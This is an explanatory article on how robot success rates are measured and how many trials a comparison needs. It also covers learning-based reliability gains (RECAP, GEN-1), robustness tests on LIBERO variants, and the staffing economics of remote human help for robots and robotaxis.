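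Holson was still impressed. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and the results changed his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but learned on a visit to the company that its robots relied entirely on cameras. The cameras worked much better than he expected, though he is still unsure whether they are enough. Demonstrations are best suited to showing that a robot can do a task at all, and the films were good evidence of that.

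The number of successes also depends on what counts as one. Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 tasks, while Understanding AI credits it with ten, presumably because the robot needed a tool for the orange. Several readers told Holson that the cleaning tasks were more for show than effective, since a robot could wave a sponge around without getting anything clean. His second round therefore includes a ketchup spill that the robot must wipe up without leaving any residue. More than seven months after he announced that round, Understanding AI reported that it knew of nobody who had claimed to solve any of the new tasks.

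Others have since claimed to do better on the first round. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) relays a claim by Xingdong Era, a Chinese robot maker, that its robot peeled an orange without a tool and 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's. The company also said it needed 32% fewer examples for the sock task. The report gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often the robot manages to peel an orange.

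### How researchers count successes

Academic papers usually give a success rate, but readers often cannot tell what it means. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues complain that many papers give little or no information about how many times the robot tried, how each attempt began or what counted as success. The researchers work at the Toyota Research Institute, which trains its own robot policies, and use their own tests to show why these details matter.

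Three people watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. It emptied the cup, hesitated over the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. A team that decides how to score such cases after the trials can raise its reported success rate without meaning to cheat.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of these, 98 define success, but no two use the same definition. One requires the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. A third measures how accurately the hand has turned an object when the robot's own controller marks the turn as complete. The survey found only 70 papers that state how many trials a success rate is based on, though it may have missed some.

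Starting positions can affect a robot's success rate more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two T-shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, with five attempts per policy at each. One policy succeeded 72% of the time and the other 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but from the other two their success rates were only 30% and 50%. A team that tested only the three easy arrangements would have reported 100% for either policy.

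A robot's surroundings can affect its success rate even when the starting arrangement stays the same. The 72% policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the arrangements. After somebody reorganized the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same four. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers suspect that something in the surroundings had changed, and they noticed only because they had recorded how each attempt began. A demonstration before the move would have overstated how well the policy worked afterwards.

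Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criterion before testing and having somebody else do the scoring. Evaluators should use image overlays or marks on the table to return objects to the same places. When comparing policies, they should alternate between them in one session without knowing which is running. The people who recorded the training demonstrations should not run the tests, because they know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

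The researchers also suggest scoring each step of a task. One of their policies for cooking pancakes succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. It flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to pick it up afterwards. A user would still care about the low overall success rate, but an engineer would learn more from the step scores, since nearly all the remaining work is in picking up the pancake.

The institute followed much of this advice in its 2025 study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. It ran policies in random order, kept evaluators from knowing which policy they were watching, and ran 50 real-robot trials per condition. It warned that robot studies with too few trials may be measuring noise.

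### How many trials a comparison needs

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot policies often stop after 10 to 60 trials. If an old policy succeeds 60% of the time and a new one 70%, a test with 20 trials of each will put the old one ahead about one time in five and show a tie about one time in ten.

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many trials would be enough. By convention, the team accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average, each policy needs about

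*n* = [1.96 · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

trials. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. With success rates of 60% and 70%, *p̄* is 0.65 and

*n* = (1.96 · 0.675 + 0.84 · 0.671)² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

At three minutes an attempt, testing both policies would take about 36 hours of robot time, and someone would have to reset the scene 712 times. Halving the difference between their success rates would roughly quadruple the number of trials, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

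| True success rates of the two policies | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|
| 60% and 85% | 49 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 99% | 100 |
| 99% and 99.9% | about 1,060 |

Fifty trials are enough to confirm a large improvement when success rates are low, but as robots get better, each further tenfold cut in the failure rate becomes harder to detect. If a laboratory runs 50 attempts with a policy that succeeds 99% of the time and 50 with one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, it will most likely see no failures from the better policy and at most one from the other. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a policy has reached 99.9% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

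A team could save time by checking results during the trial and stopping as soon as the new policy looks better, but with an ordinary test this raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. A lucky streak at any point is enough to end the trial. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that allows early stopping without raising the false alarm rate.

The evaluator starts with a score of 1, then runs each policy once and gives each run a mark *r* between 0 and 1. The score is then multiplied by

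1 + *ξ* · (*r*(new) − *r*(old)),

where *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1, chosen only from earlier results. It works like the stake in a bet on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average, whatever the stake, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as it does and announce an improvement, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the stake stays at 0.5, a success by the new policy paired with a failure by the old one multiplies the score by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. Eight such wins without a loss are enough.

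Snyder and colleagues tried their method on results from more than 4,500 runs on real robots and 2,000 in simulation. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. Scoring partial progress usually separated two policies faster than recording only success or failure. But cutting 356 trials by 70% would still leave about 107 for each policy, more than most teams run. The method also shows only which policy is better in the test room, so it could not have predicted the trouble in the reorganized laboratory.

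### An outside test of seven policies

Some researchers have begun testing other people's policies under the same conditions. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) compared seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding a tea towel and pushing a cable into a clip. They used robot arms that cost about $150 each, in workspaces walled with cardboard. They trained every policy on the same 50 demonstrations of each task, then ran it about 30 times per task. An operator reset the scene by hand and scored each run.

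The policies failed in 1,739 of 2,518 runs, or 69%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, succeeding cleanly in 47.6% of its runs, while the other six ranged from 15% to 35%. No policy got the cable into the clip.

The success rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. π0.5 succeeded 86% of the time at passing a cube from one arm to the other, but only 23% of the time at opening a lamp's door. Diffusion Policy, which had no general training on other tasks, opened the lamp's door 73% of the time. A developer who published only π0.5's four best tasks could have truthfully reported an average of 74%.

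The difference between these figures and the ones developers publish does not measure exaggeration, because the developers' figures come from different tasks and usually from better robots. The arms in this test have five joints plus a gripper, and 50 demonstrations is a small amount of training data. Physical Intelligence used 176 for the sock alone. Selvaraj and colleagues say that their ranking does not estimate the best each method can do, and that the success rates depend on how they trained the policies and connected them to the robots.

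Some conditions probably made the policies look worse. One camera was pointing slightly the wrong way and another was blurry for every policy except MolmoAct 2. Several objects wore out during the tests, including the Velcro used in the cable tasks. Runs had no fixed time limit, so a run could count as a failure because the operator gave up on it. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a paper by the same researchers that releases all the recordings, adds that each label is one operator's judgement and that nobody recorded where the objects started.

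π0.5's 47.6% happens to be close to the 52% that Physical Intelligence reported for the Humanoid Olympics. The models, robots, tasks and amounts of data all differed, so this does not confirm the company's figure. It does show that an outside test with a majority of failures is compatible with a developer having reported its own results honestly.

The test is more useful to someone who wants to use one of these policies on a cheap arm with an afternoon's worth of training data. That person should expect the policy to fail often, even if its developer achieved a high success rate elsewhere.

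### Whether the figures lean upward

Publishing the best result from several small tests tends to overstate the success rate. Having few trials makes the rate uncertain, but does not by itself make it too high. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 60%, and tries each version 20 times. The best of the ten will score about 76% on average, and the team may honestly believe it has found a better version. If the team ran another 20 trials with that version and reported only those, the expected rate would be 60%. With 200 trials for each version, the best would score about 65% on average.

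Selvaraj and colleagues list several unreported decisions that can inflate published success rates, including the choice of which version to test, camera placement, lighting and tuning for a particular task. People who want the robot to do well make nearly all of these decisions, so published rates are probably too high on average. This conclusion rests on incentives and opportunity, since none of the studies above measures the resulting error.

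To measure how far published success rates overstate ability, outsiders would have to test the same policy as its developers, on the same kind of robot and the same tasks. The closest case is the T-shirt policy whose success rate fell from 65% to zero, but there the researchers were checking their own work and made only eight attempts after the move. Selvaraj and colleagues have not yet tested whether success rates agree even between two of their own workspaces built to the same plan. They note that in RoboArena, a test shared among several laboratories, evaluators judge which of two policies did better, because success rates from different sites are not comparable.

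How much a claim overstates a robot's ability probably depends heavily on the kind of claim. A video can make a robot that succeeds 5% of the time look flawless. An average success rate leaves much less room for exaggeration when an outsider chose the tasks and the failures are published too, and the 52% that Physical Intelligence reported this way is modest. Epoch AI, a research organization, assesses robots on their kinds of failure, speed, cost and performance in new places as well as their success rates.

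Small decisions about which failures to count matter most when the success rate is high. If a company leaves out two failures in every hundred attempts because it blames another machine for them, it reports a true success rate of 97% as 99%, and the robot appears to fail a third as often as it does. At 52%, leaving out the same two failures would raise the rate by only one point. AGIBOT's 99.99% on the tablet line would drop to 99.9% if its count had missed about ten stoppages a day. Outsiders could look for missed stoppages in the live broadcast, which they couldn't do with a published success rate alone.

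## Whether learning has flattened the tail so far

Since November 2025, two robotics companies have published results that show how far learning can reduce failures. Physical Intelligence let its robots practise and trained them on their own mistakes. Generalist trained a model on half a million hours of recordings of people handling objects. Both report much higher success rates on tasks their robots repeat in familiar settings. When other researchers moved a camera or an object, mostly in simulation, the success rates of robot models often fell sharply.

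### How RECAP trains a robot on its own attempts

A policy that only imitates people tends to turn small mistakes into large ones. If a robot grips a shirt slightly off center, it ends up in a situation its training demonstrations never covered, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Physical Intelligence (2025) writes in *π∗0.6* that demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

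The company's answer is a training method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the research paper of the same name, start with a vision-language-action model that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. They then specialize it for one task:

1. The model learns to imitate people's demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
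3. A second, smaller network learns from all these recordings to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. A failure counts as a very large number of steps.
4. The researchers use these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected.
5. The model trains again on all the recordings, good and bad, with the labels attached. When the robot works, it always receives the "better" label, so it produces the kind of action that earned it.

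The researchers can repeat steps 2 to 5 as often as they like. The labels depend on a quantity called the advantage. Let *V*(*t*) be minus the estimated number of steps remaining at step *t*. The advantage of what the robot did over the next 50 steps is

*A* = *V*(*t* + 50) − *V*(*t*) − 50.

Suppose the network estimates that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 530. The robot is 20 steps further along than expected, so *A* is 20. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 700, *A* is −150. The researchers usually set the threshold for the "better" label so that about 40% of the practice data passed, and they always gave the label to human corrections.

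This method can trace a failure to an earlier mistake. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket for the coffee) at the wrong angle, it may fail only when it tries to insert the portafilter. With a good estimate, the predicted outcome worsens when the robot makes the bad grip, so the model learns to avoid that grip.

### What practice achieved

To isolate the effect of practice, Amin and colleagues compared each final model with the same model after it had learned from demonstrations but before it had practised. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

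| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Success above 90% after one round, throughput up by half after two |
| Folding button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
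| Assembling boxes | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600, plus 360 with corrections in each | Throughput doubled after two rounds, having first dropped |

The final success rates were above 90% on every task except button-up shirts. Most of the remaining failures with boxes were timeouts, which might matter less to a factory than crushed boxes.

Halving the failure rate adds about a third of a nine, so going from 90% to 99% takes a little over three halvings. The paper's "roughly halves" is more cautious than the company's announcement, which said that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. With a final rate above 90%, that would mean at least a fivefold cut in failures, or 0.7 of a nine.

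Further halvings of the failure rate may take more practice, because a better robot produces fewer failures to learn from. The espresso robot made 843 practice attempts, about 47 hours of work if each took 200 seconds. If it began with a success rate of 80%, about 170 attempts would have failed. A robot with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once in the same number of attempts. It would have to make coffee nonstop for around 13 months to fail 170 times.

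RECAP avoids part of this problem by learning from successful attempts too. A fumbled grip can worsen the estimate even if the robot recovers, so the model can learn from near misses, which are probably more common than failures. But near misses don't help much with a rare fault unless they resemble it. Years of handling well-cut cardboard would not prepare a robot for the badly cut sheets that stuck together in the chocolate factory.

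Amin and colleagues also tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often made this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. They credit the robot's own practice alone, although their appendix also lists 658 attempts with human corrections for this test. Either way, it took more than a thousand attempts to fix one fault with one shirt in one starting position. Springenberg's robot needed only 30 to 50 corrections to stop pressing coffee grounds too hard, so the effort needed for a fix varies a lot. Like that fix, this one removed a single cause of failure, and practice replaced some of the engineers' work.

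The process also still needed people to score the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

### GEN-1 and its unbroken runs

In April 2026, Generalist followed GEN-0 with GEN-1, which was trained on nearly twice as many hours of the same kind of recordings. With about one hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 that had no general training beforehand.

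These averages match the three tasks for which Generalist published separate figures. Without general training, the success rate was 2% for servicing robot vacuums, 13% for folding boxes and 42% for packing phones. GEN-0 reached 50%, 81% and 62%, and GEN-1 reached 99% on all three. The average rose from 64% to 99% in five months, which cut the failure rate 36-fold and added about one and a half nines of reliability. That is far faster than Brooks or Karpathy would lead us to expect, but all of it happened below 99.9%, the level from which Brooks estimates ten years for each further nine.

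The first improvement, from 19% to 64%, is good evidence for learning from people's activity, because both figures come from versions of GEN-0. The second, to 99%, does not show what more data alone would have achieved. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but it also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

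Generalist does not report how many attempts its 99% figures are based on, but it published videos of long runs without an intervention. If the attempts in a run were independent, none failed, and the company did not pick that run from several, the equation for clean records gives a lower bound on the success rate.

| Task | Attempts in a row | Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance that a 99% robot gets this far |
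|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 97.0% | 37% |
| Folding boxes, servicing vacuums | 200 | 98.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.83% | one in 72 million |

The shorter runs are consistent with a 99% success rate but do not establish it. A less reliable robot could also produce them if the company kept filming. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds. At that speed, a robot with a 97% success rate would need on average about 670 attempts, or just under three hours, to produce 100 successes in a row.

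The block-packing run is much harder to explain by selection. Even a robot with a 99.5% success rate would need about 1.7 million attempts on average to get 1,800 successes in a row. GEN-1 is therefore very reliable at packing blocks, unless some failures went uncounted. That is possible because Generalist describes these as runs without intervention, and a robot can drop a block and carry on without help.

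GEN-1 also recovered from some mishaps in ways that Generalist says were well outside its training data. When a washer slipped in the gripper, the robot might set it down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to change its grip, or use its other hand. We would expect this kind of general recovery skill if the data argument is right. Generalist doesn't say how often such recoveries worked, and it warns that improvised behavior can be a liability when it isn't what the user wants. It also says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on some tasks, and that others would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

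### What small changes do to a high score

Near-perfect scores have been common for some time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for imperceptibly small shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score well by memorizing movements.

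When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, the success rates of two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0, fell to zero. The newer π0.5 handled larger shifts and kept a 38% success rate in one group of tasks. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper.

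*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the same tasks, one at a time. The table shows results for two of the models tested, which scored 94.2% and 97.1% on the original tasks. The last column shows results for a method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026), which calculates movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Method from May 2026 |
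|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

The good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction. When they changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, models tended to go for the soup anyway, and success fell almost to zero.

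Robustness has improved since then. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites overall scores on LIBERO-Plus of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, an open model. The simple average of OpenVLA-OFT's seven scores is about 73%, so π0.5 fails roughly half as often, a gain of another third of a nine. VLANeXt's score may overstate its robustness, because its developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on this test.

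A high score on the original tasks is still a poor guide to performance after a change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO attempts but, without further training, in only 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions, a sixfold rise in its failure rate. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.7% in one of 22 settings and zero in three others.

The size of the change matters too. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model succeeded 63% of the time with the mildest of three camera shifts, 46% with the middle one and 29% with the largest. With extra objects on the table, its success rate instead rose from 72% to 81.5% as the researchers increased the disturbance.

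These tests probably exaggerate the trouble a factory would have, because a factory can bolt the camera in place and start the arm from the same position every time. That would remove the two most damaging changes in the table. A home is harder to control, since furniture and other objects move. A camera on the robot's wrist also helps. After the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The models had also learned these tasks from a narrow set of simulated examples, and a robot trained on more varied data might memorize less.

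Success rates can also miss a loss of quality. Higham and colleagues looked only at successful runs and found that changed conditions could still make the robot's movements worse. In one run after a camera shift, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. That counts as a success in simulation, but a china bowl might have broken.

### More demonstrations of one task

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured how success on a real robot changed with the amount of task data. Cowling trained four policies to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls, then ran 1,340 scored attempts on a low-cost arm.

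ACT, a policy with no earlier robot training, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. General pretraining gave π0.5 a large head start, with 16 successes in 40 after 12 demonstrations and 28 after 25. But its success rate then stayed near 70%, even with 200 demonstrations. Most of its remaining failures came when it tried to grasp the ball.

Cowling warns against reading this as a limit on π0.5. He kept the length of training fixed, so a model trained on 200 demonstrations saw each one far fewer times than a model trained on 12. He also tested the robots in dimmer light than he had used for the demonstrations. ACT's 92.5% success rate comes from only 40 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 80% to 98%.

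The way he adapted π0.5 mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The model succeeded in four of 110 attempts when he adjusted less than 0.1% of its parameters, and in 130 of 200 when he retrained the whole part that produces movements. Somebody who tried only the first method would have badly underestimated the model.

Some failures had simple causes. Another policy, Diffusion Policy, hardly ever started moving, because the operator had paused for a few seconds at the start of each demonstration. Cowling cut out the pauses, and the policy began to work. More demonstrations with the same pause would not have fixed the problem.

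### Working without a reset

Most of these tests reset the scene after each attempt. In continuous work, each attempt starts from whatever the last one left behind, so small errors can build up. Tommoro Robotics reports in *Habilis-β* that models with high success rates on single attempts could deteriorate rapidly when they had to repeat a task.

The company therefore recorded about ten hours of training demonstrations as continuous streams, with the operator repeating the task without resetting the scene. It also trained its model on unstructured recordings of people controlling robots, which include many regrasps and small corrections. In the hour-long packing trial, people had to step in about three times as often when π0.5 was in control, and the robot completed 19 tasks instead of 124.

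Tommoro was testing a competitor's model, and Cowling's results show how much π0.5 depends on how people train it. Even Tommoro's own model needed help about every two minutes. Generalist filmed GEN-1 sorting car parts into kits for over an hour without intervention, which is much more impressive by this measure. But the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Tommoro counted every attempt that ran over its time limit as an intervention.

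### Evidence for the third and fourth nines

The documented gains mostly take robots to one or two nines of reliability on repeated tasks in familiar places, and developers measured most of these gains themselves. One customer, Ultra, confirmed the general trend when it told Physical Intelligence that each new generation of the company's models had been noticeably more reliable in warehouses, though Ultra is also the company's partner.

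GEN-1's 1,800 blocks are the best evidence here that a learned policy can reach well above 99% reliability, though the task was simple and the setting did not change. AGIBOT's 99.99% result in Nanchang depended on a narrow operating domain and months of conventional debugging as well as learning, so it is weak evidence of how much learning flattened the tail.

Physical Intelligence's next model did more to widen the range of tasks. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that performs as well as models specialized for single tasks, including, according to The Decoder, the RECAP-trained specialists for laundry, espresso and boxes. The model also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data, about as well as experienced operators did on their first try with that robot. Getting the same reliability from one model instead of several could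 save a great deal of work, but it doesn't bring any of those tasks closer to a 99.9% success rate.

How much work remains on a robot that succeeds 99% of the time depends on how many different causes its failures have, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. At GEN-1's speed, a phone-packing robot with that success rate would fail a hundred times in about 43 hours, so a company could soon compile a useful list of causes.

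None of the tests described here measured a 99.9% success rate in unprepared surroundings. In the trial that came closest to such surroundings, Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a home that was new to it, working for over two hours without interruption. Even if every fold was good, 50 successes support a rate of only about 94%. To support 99.9%, the robot would have to fold about 3,000 items without a failure, or 50 items in each of 60 homes, with no retraining in between.

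## What remote human help can carry

A robot that still fails once every few dozen garments can do paid work if a remote worker helps whenever it gets stuck. The customer gets folded laundry, and the operator pays for some of the worker's time. Whether this makes business sense depends on how many robots one worker can look after, which depends on the kind of help the robots need.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly. The operator has to watch continuously, so each robot needs its own operator throughout the session, and the video has to arrive with almost no delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

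In remote assistance, a person gives advice or makes a decision while the machine keeps control of its own movements. For example, a car might send a query about whether a lane is closed, and the assistant checks the camera picture and answers. A delay of a few seconds matters little if the machine can wait safely. After answering, the assistant can help another car.

On-site rescue means sending someone to the machine, for example to clear a jammed bag or tow a car. It often takes little skill, but it needs people near every site, and they may spend most of their time travelling.

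Some companies mix these methods. In letters to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026) said its driverless trucks accept only advice and pull over by themselves if they get no answer. Tesla said its operators may remotely drive a taxi at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

### How many robots one person can serve

Suppose a robot needs help every 30 minutes, for two minutes each time. It uses four minutes of help an hour, so a person who was busy every minute could serve 15 robots. More generally, if a robot needs help *c* times an hour for *m* minutes each, and the helper is busy for a share *u* of the time,

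robots per person = 60 · *u* / (*c* · *m*).

At 70% load, the answer for this robot is about 10.

The spare time keeps robots from waiting too long. If calls come at random and vary in length, averaging about two minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes when one person serves 10 robots, and about four and a half when one person serves 15. Pooling staff shortens waits much more. If ten people share 100 robots, the average wait falls to a few seconds, because at least one person is usually free. Remote staff can share calls from many sites, which is hard for rescuers who have to be in the warehouse with the robot.

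The table applies the formula to the packing robot that handles 165 items an hour. It assumes that every failure takes two minutes of a remote helper's time, that helpers are busy 70% of the time and cost $30 an hour, and that the robot works 2,000 hours a year.

| Success rate | Help needed per hour | Robots per person | Yearly cost of help per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 minutes | 1.3 | $47,000 |
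| 99% | 3.3 minutes | 13 | $4,700 |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 127 | $470 |
| 99.99% | 2 seconds | 1,270 | $47 |

Each additional nine multiplies the number of robots per person by ten but saves only a tenth as much money as the one before. Going from 90% to 99% saves about $42,000 per robot per year, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves about $420. If each of these improvements cost $1 million in engineering, the first would pay for itself within a year in a fleet of 24 robots, and the second would need a fleet of about 2,360. A small company whose failures are cheap and harmless may therefore do best to stop at 99% and pay for remote help.

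Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, used similar reasoning in November 2023. He wrote that Cruise's cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that reducing this much further would save little money. If remote staff were busy 70% of the time, one person could serve 17 to 35 such cars. But a Cruise car had struck and dragged a pedestrian the month before, and the company had stopped its driverless service. When a failure can injure someone, the wages of remote staff are a poor measure of how much reliability is worth.

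### Packing orders and folding laundry

Two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models described their remote help in February 2026. Ultra, the warehouse packing company, has a remote team that steps in when a robot has trouble. Physical Intelligence published a continuous video of one robot working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

If that means the share of time the robot worked without help, people were helping for 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. One person who spent 70% of their time helping could then serve about 19 such robots. A warehouse might find that worthwhile, although the robots would still be far from running unattended.

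The percentage does not show how the 17 minutes were spread over the shift. They could have been one bad jam or a hundred ten-second corrections, and the corrections would demand far more attention because the helper would have to work out what was happening each time. The figure also comes from a single shift, which may have gone better than most, since companies rarely publish their worst results.

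Weave builds laundry-folding robots for homes and runs some in businesses around San Francisco. Its remote specialists intervene when a robot cannot produce a presentable fold. Weave found that including its own recordings in the general training of the π0.6 model halved interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. If each intervention takes as long as before, one specialist can now serve twice as many robots.

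Physical Intelligence says that the error bars on Ultra's charts are 95% confidence intervals, but neither it nor Weave says how many loads of laundry the halving is based on. If Weave had compared one load with 16 interventions to another with eight, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. With ten loads of each kind, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same proportional drop.

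Interventions keep orders moving, and Ultra says they also generate data for improving the next version of the model. Part of a helper's wage therefore goes toward reducing the need for helpers.

### A stranger's view of the home

Remote help raises a privacy problem in homes that it mostly doesn't raise in warehouses, because the helper sees through the robot's cameras. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it said its staff could operate the robot remotely, with the owner's agreement, for chores it had not yet learned. It promised owners ways to keep NEO out of certain rooms and to blur people in the camera view.

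An owner can schedule a session for a whole chore and put private things away first. This is harder when the robot needs help unexpectedly. If it gets stuck while a child is in the bath next door, the owner must either be available to approve the connection or have given permission in advance. A robot that needs help less often therefore protects privacy as well as saving wages.

Teleoperating whole chores also gives up most of the savings in the table. A person who folds laundry through a robot for an hour is still busy for the full hour, and probably works more slowly than by hand. This arrangement makes more sense for collecting training data, or for providing help from a place where wages are lower, than for serving many homes with few people.

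### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo has disclosed more than most companies about its remote staff. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, supporting a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars would have been driving at once. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, or roughly one full-time agent for every ten cars.

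These figures imply that the agents spent an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride, since seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. The actual time spent helping cars is lower, because agents are not always busy and some of them handle collisions or check whether a car is clean.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people assist their vehicles. Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests would mislead, since the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen materially. Both claims may be true, but outsiders cannot check them without knowing how many requests there were, how many the agents answered and how many answers changed what the car did. No one can compare Waymo's mean time between interventions with a rival's, either.

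Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and says its human agents typically reply within seconds. Markey's office treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. An extra tenth of a second seems unlikely to matter much when the car can wait for advice, but it could matter if the scene changes while the agent is deciding.

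A wrong answer from a remote agent is a more serious concern. The companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's own checks did not catch the mistake, so its reliability depended partly on the agent's.

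### When the calls arrive together

The staffing formula works well when robots get stuck at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

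Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents are already busy 70% of the time, leaving the equivalent of 21 free. If 600 more cars call at once and each call takes a minute, the last car waits about 29 minutes. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark signal and called again.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Waymo also reported that the car eventually drove on in 96% of those cases. The company told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

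The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if each remote agent handles one car in isolation. A blocked car may then call for help again, making the queue longer.

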